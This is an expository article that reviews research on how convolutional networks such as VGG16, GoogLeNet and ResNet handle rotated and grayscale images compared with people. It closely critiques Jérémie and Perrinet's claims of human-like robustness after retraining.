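A CNN's accuracy, plotted against the angle of rotation, should peak at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. VGG16's scores are some evidence for this, since Jérémie and Perrinet found the network more accurate on vertically flipped photographs than on randomly rotated ones. The pattern comes partly from the way experimenters rotate pictures and partly from the pictures themselves.

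A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square picture exactly onto another pixel's place. At other angles, most pixels land between grid points, and the usual remedy, averaging the four nearest pixels, blurs fine detail. For example, a point halfway between a black pixel and a white one becomes gray. Networks that turn their filters have the same problem. *Learning to Convolve* (2019) explains that their designers can either use only quarter turns or estimate the values between grid points.

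Oblique rotation also leaves empty corners. If a square picture turns by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees within a frame of its own size, it covers this share of the frame:

2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

Turning a square picture by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty, and turning it by 45 degrees leaves about 17% empty. An equal share of the picture falls outside the frame. Software often fills the gaps with black triangles, whose long, sharp edges are unlike anything in most photographs.

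Blurring and empty corners are artefacts of the test. Tilting a camera gives a picture with a full frame and no extra blur. An experimenter can control for both by showing every picture, including the upright ones, through the same round window and with the same amount of blur.

The peaks would probably shrink under these conditions, but they might not disappear, because photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges. Quarter and half turns keep these edges horizontal or vertical, while a 45-degree turn makes them diagonal. A network trained on upright photographs has been trained on more examples of horizontal and vertical edges than of diagonal ones, so this part of the pattern reflects a real limitation of the network.

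Blurring and empty corners cannot be the main reason for GoogLeNet's trouble with rotated vehicles and buildings either. Alsallakh and colleagues used exact quarter turns, which cause neither artefact in a square picture, and the network still lost half or more of its accuracy on these groups.

### How much harm a small tilt can do

The best-known measurements of small tilts were made on networks from the 2010s. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest change to a picture that altered a classifier's answer. On natural pictures, slight combinations of shifting, rotating and resizing changed the answers of ordinary CNNs. Networks with more layers tolerated larger changes. Classifiers with similar accuracy could differ in how much change they tolerated, so accuracy on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to robustness.

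Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much accuracy a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lost when they rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of their width and height. In one test they chose the rotation and shift at random. In another they tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted the network as right only if it was right on all of them.

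The network's accuracy was 76% on unaltered pictures, 63% with a random rotation and shift, and 31% when the researchers picked the most damaging combination of rotation and shift for each picture. With rotation alone, accuracy was 68% for a random angle and 45% for the worst of 31 angles.

The 45% means that about 41% of the pictures the network classified correctly when upright were misclassified at one or more of the other angles. It doesn't mean that the network fails on more than half of all tilted pictures. The misleading angles were often scattered, so a network could be right at one tilt, wrong at a slightly larger one, then right again at a larger one still. People might also do worse if someone chose the hardest of 31 tilts for them, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't test people. The loss of eight points at random angles is the better figure to compare with human results.

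Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the loss came from cropping. They surrounded each picture with enough black to keep all of it in view after a rotation, and trained a network on these padded pictures. With random rotations and shifts, accuracy fell from 74% to 47%, a larger drop than before, so missing content cannot explain the loss. But this test has its own artefact, because the black frame was upright in all the training pictures and tilted in most of the test pictures.

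In a further check, the researchers filled the gaps left by rotation with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other, so unfamiliar borders may cause some of the damage attributed to rotation.

To test whether the training pictures caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with random rotations and shifts. For others, they made ten altered versions of each picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. They did this with ImageNet and with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

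| Pictures and training | Unaltered | Random tilt | Worst tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random alterations | 90.0% | 91.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten alterations | 91.3% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, random alterations | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten alterations | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% |

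On CIFAR-10, training with random alterations removed almost all of the accuracy loss at random tilts. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of vehicles with invertebrates, because the researchers changed only the training pictures. The filters still slid across the picture at one orientation, but the network's learned weights now also worked on tilted pictures.

On ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy at random tilts by only about a point and lowered it by ten points on unaltered pictures. The network then did slightly better on tilted pictures than on upright ones, probably because nearly every training picture had been tilted or shifted and had black gaps at the border, so it had trained on few unaltered pictures. Training on the worst of ten alterations avoided this drop in accuracy but took about six times as long.

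### What survives in the feature maps

When a network gives a wrong answer on a turned picture, its convolutional layers may have lost the information needed to recognise the object, or the information may still be there but the final layers cannot use it. An experiment with both people and networks helps to separate these possibilities.

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, used 3D computer models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. They varied each object's position, size, rotation in the plane of the picture and rotation in depth, with both rotations up to 90 degrees either way. Their software turned each object before drawing it and placing it on an ordinary photograph, so the pictures had no empty corners and the backgrounds stayed upright.

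In total, 89 people took part in ten experiments. In the main ones, they saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 25 milliseconds and a mask for 100 milliseconds, and then chose one of the four categories. Rotation in depth caused them the most difficulty. At the highest level of variation, with natural backgrounds, they were about 20 percentage points more accurate when objects did not rotate in depth. Changes in size caused the next most difficulty, followed by in-plane rotation and then changes in position.

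Rotation in depth is harder than in-plane rotation, probably because it hides parts of the object that in-plane rotation keeps in view. In a shorter test that varied only one property at a time, people's accuracy stayed high and almost constant as in-plane rotation increased. That test had only five sessions, but it agrees with the results from Toulouse.

The researchers tested two CNNs on the same task, one with 8 layers and the other a 19-layer relative of VGG16. The same kinds of variation were difficult for the networks and for people, but the networks were more accurate. When only one property changed, they scored close to 100% at every level, including the largest in-plane rotations.

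The networks did better here than their losses on ImageNet would suggest because Kheradpisheh and colleagues replaced their original final layers with a new, simple classifier. They trained it on the output of the last convolutional layer, using 300 pictures per category that varied in the same ways as the test pictures. The filters came from ordinary ImageNet training. Their responses to turned objects evidently still contained enough information to tell the four categories apart, and the new classifier learned to use that information from turned examples.

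Cohen and Welling cite earlier work that supports this. Lenc and Vedaldi found that a CNN trained on ImageNet had developed feature maps that changed predictably when the picture rotated, although nobody had designed it to do so.

Kheradpisheh and colleagues' task was easy, though. Cars differ from animals in many ways, and with only about 16 computer models per category, each model appeared around 19 times in the training pictures. The test pictures showed the same models from other angles or in other places, so the classifier could do well partly by recognising individual models. The rotations also stopped at 90 degrees, so the experiment did not test how well the same features would work for upside-down objects.

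## What does a network lose when colour is removed?

Removing colour from a picture leaves its edges in place, and most of a CNN's filters respond to them nearly as before. Only the filters that compare colours stop working, so the damage depends on how much the network relies on them for a particular category. It relies on them heavily for fruit but hardly at all for chairs. Rotating a picture, by contrast, changes the response of almost every filter that detects an oriented edge.

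### One pixel in colour and in gray

The usual formula for grayscale conversion gives each pixel the brightness

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

where R, G and B are its red, green and blue values. A CNN trained on colour pictures still needs three numbers per pixel, so the software puts Y in all three channels.

A red pixel with the values (200, 50, 50) has a brightness of 59.8 + 29.35 + 5.7, or about 95, so its gray version is (95, 95, 95). A filter that subtracts green from red gives 200 − 50 = 150 on the red pixel and 95 − 95 = 0 on the gray one. The filter gives 0 on every other gray pixel too, however bright.

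Removing colour hardly changes the output of a filter that compares brightness. For example, a filter might add up the three channels of a white pixel (255, 255, 255) and subtract the total for a red pixel next to it. If the red pixel's channels total 300 in colour and 285 in gray, the result is 765 − 300 = 465 in colour and 765 − 285 = 480 in gray.

Many learned filters do some of both. Write w_R(d), w_G(d) and w_B(d) for a filter's three weights at displacement d from its centre. In a gray picture all three multiply the same brightness, so the response at position u is

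Σ Y(u + d) [w_R(d) + w_G(d) + w_B(d)].

On gray pictures, the first layer works as if each filter had a single weight per position, equal to the sum of its three colour weights. Anything the filter had learned from differences between the channels cancels out.

Removing colour can also erase edges. A green pixel with the values (50, 126, 50) also has a brightness of about 95, so the sharp edge between a berry of that red and a leaf of this green disappears in gray. A whole outline rarely disappears, because shading usually makes an object differ from its background in brightness too.

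Removing colour gives later layers less information to work with. It still disrupts them less than a rotation does, because the edges stay in the usual feature maps and at the usual positions.

### Fruit, lifeboats and chairs

Alsallakh and colleagues, who measured how a quarter turn affects GoogLeNet, also had it classify grayscale versions of the ImageNet test pictures. They report the change in precision for each group of labels, in percentage points. Precision is the share of the pictures assigned to a group that actually belong to it.

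| Group or label | Change in precision without colour |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67 points |
| Fruits | −60 points |
| Vegetables | −43 points |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 points |
| Structures | −3 points |
| Measuring instruments | −1 point |
| Seats | 0 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |
| Lifeboats (single label) | −84 points |
| Tennis balls (single label) | −58 points |
| Lipsticks (single label) | −42 points |

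Most artefacts come in many colours, and the training pictures showed this variety, so colour filters did little to lower the loss on them. Lifeboats, tennis balls and lipsticks are exceptions because each appeared mostly in one colour in the training pictures. The network relied on that colour even though these objects have distinctive shapes. A lifeboat's shape is no harder to recognise than a car's, so this is good evidence that the training pictures matter more than the kind of object.

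The size of the drops is less certain than the pattern. The researchers describe GoogLeNet mistaking food in grayscale pictures for tableware, cookware, containers, fungus or fish. These mistakes mainly lower recall, the share of food pictures that the network finds, and lower precision only indirectly. They also call the changes drops in "accuracy", so the figures may not all match the definition of precision exactly.

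Rotation and grayscale conversion reduce accuracy on different categories. A quarter turn greatly reduced accuracy on vehicles, while removing colour hardly affected accuracy on wheeled vehicles. The quarter turn had little effect on accuracy for various kinds of fruit and vegetables, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to features based on texture and colour. A network can therefore be robust to rotation because it relies on colour, which grayscale conversion removes.

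Of the four units in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that best distinguished strawberries from other things, one responded to red objects, two to dots and bumps, and one to natural objects with a triangular shape. The red detector mattered most. It did not respond to gray or unripe strawberries, and the network often misclassified both.

People lose much less. In the experiment by Delorme and colleagues, removing colour reduced the share of food pictures that people recognised by about six percentage points. The comparison with GoogLeNet is rough, because people only had to say whether a picture contained food, while GoogLeNet had to choose one label for it. A photograph of a meal usually shows a plate as well, and GoogLeNet was marked wrong if it chose "plate".

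Tests on other collections also show that the loss depends on the categories. The review *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* describes experiments in which Buhrmester and colleagues trained networks on colour pictures and tested them on gray ones. The error rate rose by about 8% on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are kinds of animals and vehicles. It rose more on CIFAR-100, with its hundred categories, and on a collection of landscapes, especially for categories that colour largely defines. It hardly changed when the networks had to tell people from background.

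### Colour and shape in later layers

If a network kept colour and shape separate through its final layers, removing colour would take away one of two independent clues. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) tested whether networks do this. They gave five CNNs pictures of 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation, and compared the responses in successive layers.

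One experiment measured, for each object, how similar a network's responses to 12 colours were. If the network represents colour and shape independently, the pattern of similarities should be the same for every object. For example, if its responses to a red and an orange cup are alike, its responses to a red and an orange shoe should be equally alike. The patterns were nearly the same in the early layers but differed increasingly in later ones, and this increase was much larger in trained networks than in untrained ones.

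So a unit in a late layer may respond to a certain shape mainly when it has a certain colour. Removing the colour could then weaken the response to the shape as well. That would help explain why networks recognise gray lifeboats so poorly, but Taylor and Xu did not test gray pictures, and they chose their equal-brightness colours to study something else.

The training task also affects how a network represents colour. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, a ResNet-18 trained to name objects grouped colours in its final layer into categories similar to those people use, but another trained only to tell man-made scenes from natural ones did not. How much a network depends on colour is therefore partly a result of its training task.

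### Children who gained sight late

The way human vision develops might explain why people can still recognise things well in grayscale pictures. Newborns see little colour because their cones, the colour-sensitive cells in the eye, are immature. They may therefore learn to recognise things from brightness first and add colour later.

In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested this idea with ten people who were born blind and gained sight late through Project Prakash, which treats children in India who have dense cataracts in both eyes. Their eyes had matured by the time of surgery, so they saw in full colour almost from the start and never had a nearly colourless phase.

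The participants named pictured objects, such as a tree, a bus or a stack of books, first in gray and then in colour. They were between 8 and 26 years old, according to The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024). They could tell colours apart well in a separate test with coloured discs. Months or years after surgery, they still recognised markedly fewer objects in gray than in colour, whereas children of the same ages with normal sight did equally well with gray and coloured pictures.

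Wallis and Martin (2025) reanalysed the data in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* and reached a different conclusion. Some of the children with normal sight were right on nearly every picture, grayscale or coloured, so colour could hardly improve their scores. The original analysis compared gains in percentage points, which treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second rise halves the number of mistakes.

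Wallis and Martin used log-odds instead, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of a correct answer. On this scale, the rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. With this measure, the late-sighted group no longer benefited more from colour than the others. Depending on the assumptions they started from, the data were between 3 and 33 times as probable if colour helped both groups equally as if it helped one group more.

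Henrik Singmann, a referee for Wallis and Martin's paper, reproduced both results, finding a difference between the groups when he used percentages and none when he used log-odds. He argued that the choice between the scales depends on which assumptions about people's scores seem more believable.

Everyone also saw the gray versions first, so some of the improvement in colour may have come from seeing the same objects again. Wallis and Martin raised this in an earlier version of their paper and later removed it because it did not follow from their statistical analysis, but it remains a weakness. With only ten late-sighted participants, the study is at most suggestive about how people come to tolerate gray pictures.

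### Networks that start in gray

Vogelsang and colleagues also trained AlexNet, a 2012 CNN, in four ways: on gray pictures only, on colour pictures only, on gray then colour, and on colour then gray. The network results do not depend on the dispute about the children.

MIT News's *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* reports that the network trained first on gray pictures and then on colour ones recognised both kinds and also tolerated changes of hue. The network trained only on colour pictures did well on those and poorly otherwise. Accounts of the network trained on colour first and then gray differ in emphasis. MIT News writes that it was less accurate on gray pictures than the gray-first network, while Yale Scientific's *Hue’s the Thing…* describes it as very good on gray pictures but no longer good on colour ones.

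The formula for the first layer helps explain why starting training on gray pictures works. All three channels of a gray picture contain the same numbers, so each training step changes a filter's red, green and blue weights by the same amount. The weights differ only because they started at different small random values. The filter therefore mostly adds up the channels of a colour picture, and responds to it almost as it would to a gray one. A network that starts training on colour pictures can instead learn filters that give zero on every gray pixel.

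When the gray-first network starts training on colour pictures, it already classifies many of them correctly. Its loss is low, so further training is unlikely to replace its filters. According to MIT News, the researchers found that these networks kept relying mainly on brightness.

It is less clear that the order itself matters. A network tends to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else, so the reverse order may do badly simply because the colour pictures came first. Training on a random mix of gray and colour pictures would avoid this problem, but none of the four networks trained that way.

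Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) examined another part of the developmental explanation in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*. Brains change less easily as they age, and this loss of plasticity might protect what a child learns first. The researchers imitated the loss by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

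They trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, with the first 50 in gray and the last 50 in colour. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 in one version and fell to 0.001 halfway through in another. They ran each version three times and also tested the other three training orders. The gray-first network again did better across gray and colour pictures than the colour-only and colour-first networks, but the gray-only network also generalised well.

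Lowering the learning rate helped only a little, and mattered less than the choice of training pictures. In parallel experiments with blurred pictures it added at most six percentage points, and the gains on gray pictures were similarly small. Of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer, 86 ended up less sensitive to colour when the rate fell, so the network kept more of what it had learned in gray. But the timing of the drop made no notable difference, and the benefits were even smaller in a ResNet.

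Removing colour can also help a network learn from blurred pictures. Babies' vision is blurry and nearly colourless. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that were blurred at first and gradually became sharp. This made it better at telling apart everyday categories such as dogs, fish and cars, but only if the pictures were gray. This may be because blurring leaves large patches of colour intact, and a network that can use those patches has less need to learn outlines.

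Colour seems to matter very little for recognising faces. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2025), in *What's Color Got to Do With It?*, found that deep CNNs trained on gray faces were virtually as accurate as those trained on the same faces in colour, even when the test pictures were in colour. Shallower networks relied on colour more. The result shows that training in colour is unnecessary for this task, but not that a network trained in colour would cope with gray faces.

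### Sharing filters across hues

A network's design can also reduce its dependence on particular colours. In 2023, Lengyel and colleagues proposed colour-equivariant networks, which apply each filter in several hue-shifted versions. Cohen and Welling had earlier done the same with rotated versions.

A simple example uses three versions of one filter, each for a different hue. Moving every hue a third of the way round the colour circle turns (R, G, B) into (B, R, G), so the red pixel (200, 50, 50) becomes the green pixel (50, 200, 50). A filter with the channel weights (1, −1, 0) gives 150 on the red pixel but −150 on the green one, which the network replaces with zero. Shifting the weights in the same way gives a second version, (0, 1, −1), which gives 150 on the green pixel. The third version, (−1, 0, 1), gives 150 on the blue pixel (50, 50, 200).

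A change of hue now moves the response from one version's feature map to another's. If the later layers share their weights across the versions in a matching way, the network can recognise a blue lifeboat from what it learned about an orange one. It also retains information about which version responded, so it can still tell the two colours apart when that is useful.

On a gray picture, all three versions of the filter respond identically, because the response depends only on the sum of the weights across channels, and shifting the weights between channels leaves that sum unchanged. For example, all three give zero on the pixel (95, 95, 95). The extra versions therefore add no information. Colour equivariance could still help indirectly if sharing filters across hues leads the network to rely more on shape, but the design does not guarantee this.

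### When colour is the answer

Complete invariance to grayscale conversion would be a mistake for some tasks. A classifier that always gives a colour picture and its gray version the same answer must give the same answer to any two colour pictures with the same gray version. The red pixel (200, 50, 50) and the green pixel (50, 126, 50) both become gray 95. If a ripe and an unripe berry differ only in these colours, the classifier cannot tell them apart.

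Whether a network should rely on colour depends on the labels. Colour should not decide the label "strawberry", because an unripe strawberry is still a strawberry, but it often has to decide the label "ripe". Alsallakh and colleagues give the example of green snakes, which are hard to distinguish from similar snakes without colour. Priti Gupta, one of the leaders of the study with late-sighted children, told The Hindu that people can recognise food without colour but need colour to see that it has gone bad.

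Alsallakh and colleagues suggest adding gray versions of pictures to the training set for categories that depend too much on colour. If the set also keeps the colour versions, the network can learn to use colour when it is present and manage without it when it is absent. For example, if nobody could tell from a gray picture whether a berry is ripe, the loss is lowest when the network answers confidently and correctly for the colour version and, for the gray one, gives probabilities that match how often such berries are ripe.

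## Does retraining on an everyday question bring human-like robustness?

VGG16 learned to choose among 1,000 ImageNet labels, a task people rarely face. Jérémie and Perrinet argue that networks trained on such specialised tasks generalise poorly, and that a question like "is there an animal?" is closer to what vision evolved for. They retrained VGG16 on that question and concluded that the retrained networks reproduce people's robustness to rotation and grayscale conversion.

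VGG16 handled flipped and grayscale pictures before any retraining, and it handled pictures at every angle only after training on altered ones. These results suggest that the everyday question was not responsible for the network's robustness, and that an unnatural training task is not the main reason networks fail on rotated pictures.

### Three questions from one collection

To build their picture sets, Jérémie and Perrinet wrote a program that takes a word such as "animal", finds every ImageNet label under it in WordNet, and downloads random photographs with those labels. It adds an equal number of photographs with other labels. In an early version of the paper, *Ultra-fast image categorization in vivo and in silico* (2022), they counted 397 animal labels among the 1,000. They did not count photographs of people as animals.

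For each question, the researchers trained the networks on 2,000 photographs, used another 800 (the validation set) to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the networks on 1,200 more. The second question was whether a photograph contains an artifact, meaning a man-made object. The third was a control with arbitrary categories, which the researchers defined by drawing 500 labels at random.

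ImageNet's training set is about 640 times as large as this set of 2,000 photographs, so the retrained networks depended heavily on what VGG16 had already learned.

### Six ways to get a yes or no

The simplest version, LUT (for "look-up table"), is VGG16 without retraining. Its output counts as "yes" if the probabilities for the 397 animal labels add up to more than 0.5.

The other versions replace the last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new layer that has a single output. The layer below supplies 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, which summarise the picture. The new layer multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

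s = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training lowers the same kind of loss as in VGG16's original training, but the probabilities are now p for "animal" and 1 − p for "no animal". In the version called TLC, training changes only this last layer, which has 4,097 adjustable numbers out of VGG16's roughly 138 million. TLA also starts from VGG16's trained weights, but training can change all of them. Both versions use transfer learning, which means retraining part or all of a trained network on a new task.

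TLC and TLA were trained on unaltered photographs. Two more versions, TLDA and TLAA, followed the TLC procedure but added data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. For TLDA, the software rotated every training picture by a random angle and also flipped it horizontally, flipped it vertically and turned it gray, each with a 50% chance. TLAA used AutoAugment, a ready-made function that applies randomly chosen alterations to each picture.

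The last version, SLS, started from random weights and reached an accuracy of 0.64 on the animal question. Jérémie and Perrinet attribute the low accuracy to the limited computing they allowed, though 2,000 pictures are also very few for a network of this size.

| Version | Unaltered | Vertical flip | Grayscale | Pictures of Serre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels added up (LUT) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
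| Last layer retrained (TLC) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| All layers retrained (TLA) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Last layer, with rotations, flips and gray (TLDA) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Last layer, with AutoAugment (TLAA) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

VGG16 without retraining was the most accurate in every column. It lost three points each on vertically flipped and gray pictures, and the retrained versions lost two or three. Horizontal flips changed none of the accuracies.

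With 1,200 test pictures, chance alone can move a score by about a percentage point in either direction, so the order of the retrained versions in the first three columns means little. The last column uses the photographs of Serre and colleagues, which do not come from ImageNet. There, a score of 0.95 means about 60 mistakes and 0.88 means about 144, a gap too wide to be due to chance. Retraining with AutoAugment therefore made the network considerably worse on unfamiliar upright pictures.

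Training on gray pictures brought no measurable benefit either. Half of TLDA's training pictures were gray and none of TLC's were, yet both scored 0.95 on grayscale pictures. Animals are an easy case because colour does little to identify them.

### Where the tolerance of rotation came from

Random rotation separated the versions much more clearly. LUT fell from 0.99 to 0.85 on the animal question and from 0.98 to 0.83 on the artifact question. Jérémie and Perrinet then tested the animal networks at angles through a full circle. Only TLDA and TLAA stayed accurate at every angle. TLAA averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

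TLC trained on the same question as TLDA and TLAA, with unaltered versions of the same photographs, and it was not robust at every angle. Neither was TLA, although all of its layers could adapt to the question. The everyday question was therefore not enough to make a network robust at every angle, and the altered training pictures accounted for the difference.

Jérémie and Perrinet reach this conclusion themselves in the results section of the published paper, where they credit the robustness to data augmentation. In an earlier version, they credited it to transfer learning in almost the same sentence. The retrained networks they compared on rotated pictures in that version had been trained on altered pictures, so they could not separate the two causes. They added networks trained without alterations to the published version, so the two could be separated, but in the abstract they still attribute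 the robustness to "these re-trained models" in general.

A new last layer can bring tolerance of rotation even if the filters stay the same. Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers is 4 for upright animals and 0 for turned ones, while another is 1 for animals at any angle. Both are 0 for everything else. Training on upright pictures gives the first number more weight, because it separates animals from other things more strongly. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −2, an upright animal gets a sum of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A turned animal gets −1.5 and a probability of 0.18, so the network misses it.

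If many training pictures are turned, relying on the first number produces a high loss, so training gives the second more weight. With weights of 0.25 and 4 and the same constant, the upright animal gets a probability of 0.95 and the turned one 0.88. Pictures without an animal get 0.12 in both cases. Training has only shifted weight between the same two numbers, toward the one that survives rotation.

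This account assumes that the earlier layers stayed fixed, which is not quite certain. In PyTorch, the software library behind these networks, a programmer freezes a weight by setting its "requires_grad" property to false. An earlier notebook from the same project, *Experimenting with transfer learning for visual categorization* (Jérémie, 2021), misspells the property as "require_grad", which PyTorch accepts without freezing anything. If the 2023 code contained the same mistake, all layers changed in every retrained version, and TLC and TLA were the same procedure. The comparison between altered and unaltered training pictures would still be valid, but it would no longer follow that VGG16's original filters were good enough.

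PyTorch's standard version of AutoAugment rotates pictures by no more than 30 degrees, and the notebook uses the standard settings. Yet TLAA tended to be slightly more robust to rotation than TLDA, which was trained with rotation applied to every picture. If the settings had not changed by 2023, TLAA must have been robust to angles well beyond those in its training.

Part of the reason may be that the largest angles were not the hardest. VGG16 already did fairly well at quarter and half turns, where all the curves peaked. It did worst at the angles in between, which leave empty corners in the picture. PyTorch fills these corners with black by default, so training on even small rotations would have adapted the last layer to black corners. Some of the gain may therefore come from better handling of this artefact rather than of rotation itself.

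Retraining also made the network worse on upright pictures. On 1,200 upright pictures, TLAA made about 60 mistakes and LUT made 12. On the same pictures rotated, TLAA made about 108 and LUT made 180. By these figures, TLAA would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 40% of the pictures were rotated. The network without retraining is therefore the better choice for a collection of ordinary photographs.

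### Does the question have to be natural?

The artifact question gave much the same results as the animal question, although the need to spot umbrellas and sewing machines is very unlikely to have shaped the evolution of vision. If it matters here whether a category is "natural", the word can only mean that the pictures in the category have something visible in common.

The random control was meant to test this. A network retrained on the arbitrary categories scored close to the 0.64 of the network trained from scratch. Jérémie and Perrinet explain that VGG16's existing weights do not match such a task. That is plausible, because animals share features such as fur and eyes, which a last layer can use to recognise species that were not in its training pictures. Arbitrary labels share no such features, so the network has to learn each one separately, and 2,000 pictures provide only about two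 to four examples of each.

In the control, VGG16 without retraining also scored close to chance on the random categories, which is hard to understand. A network that usually finds the exact label should also find the right category, however arbitrary, if its probabilities are added up over the correct list of labels. The result suggests that the list didn't match the pictures, so it is weak evidence about what VGG16 can do.

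### Mistakes that a yes/no question hides

Suppose VGG16 gives an upright Tibetan terrier a probability of 0.90 for the correct label. When the picture is rotated, the network gives 0.20 to Tibetan terrier, 0.35 to a kind of spaniel, 0.30 to other dogs and 0.15 to "mop". It is now wrong on the original task, but the probabilities for animals add up to 0.85, so it still correctly answers yes to the animal question.

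Rotation has moved most of the probability to wrong labels, but the yes/no score is unaffected because the answer changes only when more than half of the total moves outside the 397 animal labels. LUT's 14-point loss on rotated pictures therefore comes from cases where the network mistook an animal for something else, or the reverse. It doesn't measure how often the network confused one animal with another.

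Jérémie's notebook illustrates how much the number of possible answers matters, even for upright pictures. He tested VGG16 on photographs from ten ImageNet labels. When it could choose among all 1,000 labels, its first choice was correct for 72% of the pictures. When he kept only the outputs for the ten labels and rescaled them to add up to 1, the correct label received an average probability of 94%. He interprets the difference as overconfidence, but at least part of it must come from removing 990 wrong answers, which makes the task much easier.

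Asking a broad question is fair in itself, since people who recognise an upside-down dog may not know its breed either, and their answer also counts as correct. But a high score on a broad question does not show that the network recognises rotated objects as well as upright ones, and the study did not measure VGG16's accuracy on exact labels after rotation.

The rule for adding up the labels may also affect which mistakes the network makes. If rotation made a picture so confusing that VGG16 spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 labels, the animal labels would add up to 0.397 and the answer would always be no. LUT may therefore tend to miss animals in turned pictures. With upside-down pictures, people in the Toulouse experiments tended to report animals that weren't there. Jérémie and Perrinet give only overall accuracies, which are not enough to confirm this difference.

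### "On par with human performance"

Jérémie and Perrinet use the phrase "human-like robustness" for the 0.85 that VGG16 scored on rotated photographs before any retraining. If that were right, VGG16 would already have been as robust as a person and would not have needed retraining to become so.

The human score in Jérémie and Perrinet's table, 0.80, comes from the study by Serre and colleagues and is for upright pictures, so it doesn't show how well people handle rotation. In the Toulouse experiment, people scored 94.8% on upside-down photographs with no visual mask. Jérémie and Perrinet modelled their rotated pictures on those of Guyonneau and colleagues, whose observers had a different task, and no people classified the rotated pictures used to test the network.

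Because the humans and networks took different tests, comparing their losses is more informative than comparing their scores. The next table shows the share of its margin above chance that each group lost. The human figures come from the Toulouse experiments.

| Alteration | People | VGG16 without retraining (LUT) | VGG16 with AutoAugment (TLAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down (people) or vertically flipped (networks) | 3% | 6% | 4% |
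| No colour | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Rotation by any angle | no comparable figure | 29% | 9% |

Because the published scores have only two decimals, the networks' percentages could be off by about two percentage points. On gray pictures, the network is about as robust as people, with or without retraining. On upside-down pictures, the differences are small.

Augmentation did help with rotation by any angle, reducing the accuracy loss by about two thirds. The remaining 9% is probably still more than people would lose, since people's accuracy barely changed across the 16 orientations that Guyonneau and colleagues tested, but this is uncertain.

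Jérémie and Perrinet could have compared people and networks directly on the same task by running the networks on turned pictures. They had the pictures of Serre and colleagues, and 14 people had already classified such pictures turned by 90 and 180 degrees, with the same mask. The paper gives only the networks' scores on upright pictures.

Jérémie and Perrinet call TLAA the best fit to the human data because its accuracy changes least when pictures are altered. It also comes closest to the human accuracy of 0.80 on the upright pictures of Serre and colleagues, but only because it makes more mistakes than the other versions, so this closeness does not show that it has become more like a person.

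People and networks may not agree on what looks like an animal. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded brain activity from the scalp while people looked at animals, ordinary objects and objects made to look like animals. The first responses to the lookalikes were very similar to those for real animals. Signals that reflected what the lookalikes really were came later and were weaker. Feedforward CNNs do not share this bias towards animals. Because the bias appears so early in people, the networks' lack of feedback is unlikely to explain the difference.

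Such lookalikes are uncommon in Jérémie and Perrinet's photographs, so a network could score well on their test while treating a teddy bear quite differently from how human vision does in the first fraction of a second.

### Fewer layers and shuffled pictures

Jérémie and Perrinet also examined which parts of the network matter for its tolerance of rotation. Starting from the end, they removed up to 12 of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, then retrained what was left with AutoAugment and repeated the tests.

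Removing eight layers leaves the network with five. A filter in the last remaining layer responds to a patch of 24 × 24 pixels, compared with 196 × 196 in the full network. On upright pictures, the shortened network still detected animals about as well as the model of Serre and colleagues, and it took 2.7 milliseconds per picture instead of 5.7. On rotated pictures, its accuracy averaged only 0.73, against 0.91 for the full network, and varied more from angle to angle.

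The shortened network is also less accurate on upright pictures, which explains part of this 18-point gap. Still, the result suggests that small features can be enough to spot an upright animal, while tolerance of rotation depends more on the later layers. The two versions of the paper differ on the shortest networks, those with nine to twelve layers removed. In 2022, Jérémie and Perrinet found that the accuracy of these networks on upright pictures fell close to chance, whereas the published paper describes only a slight drop.

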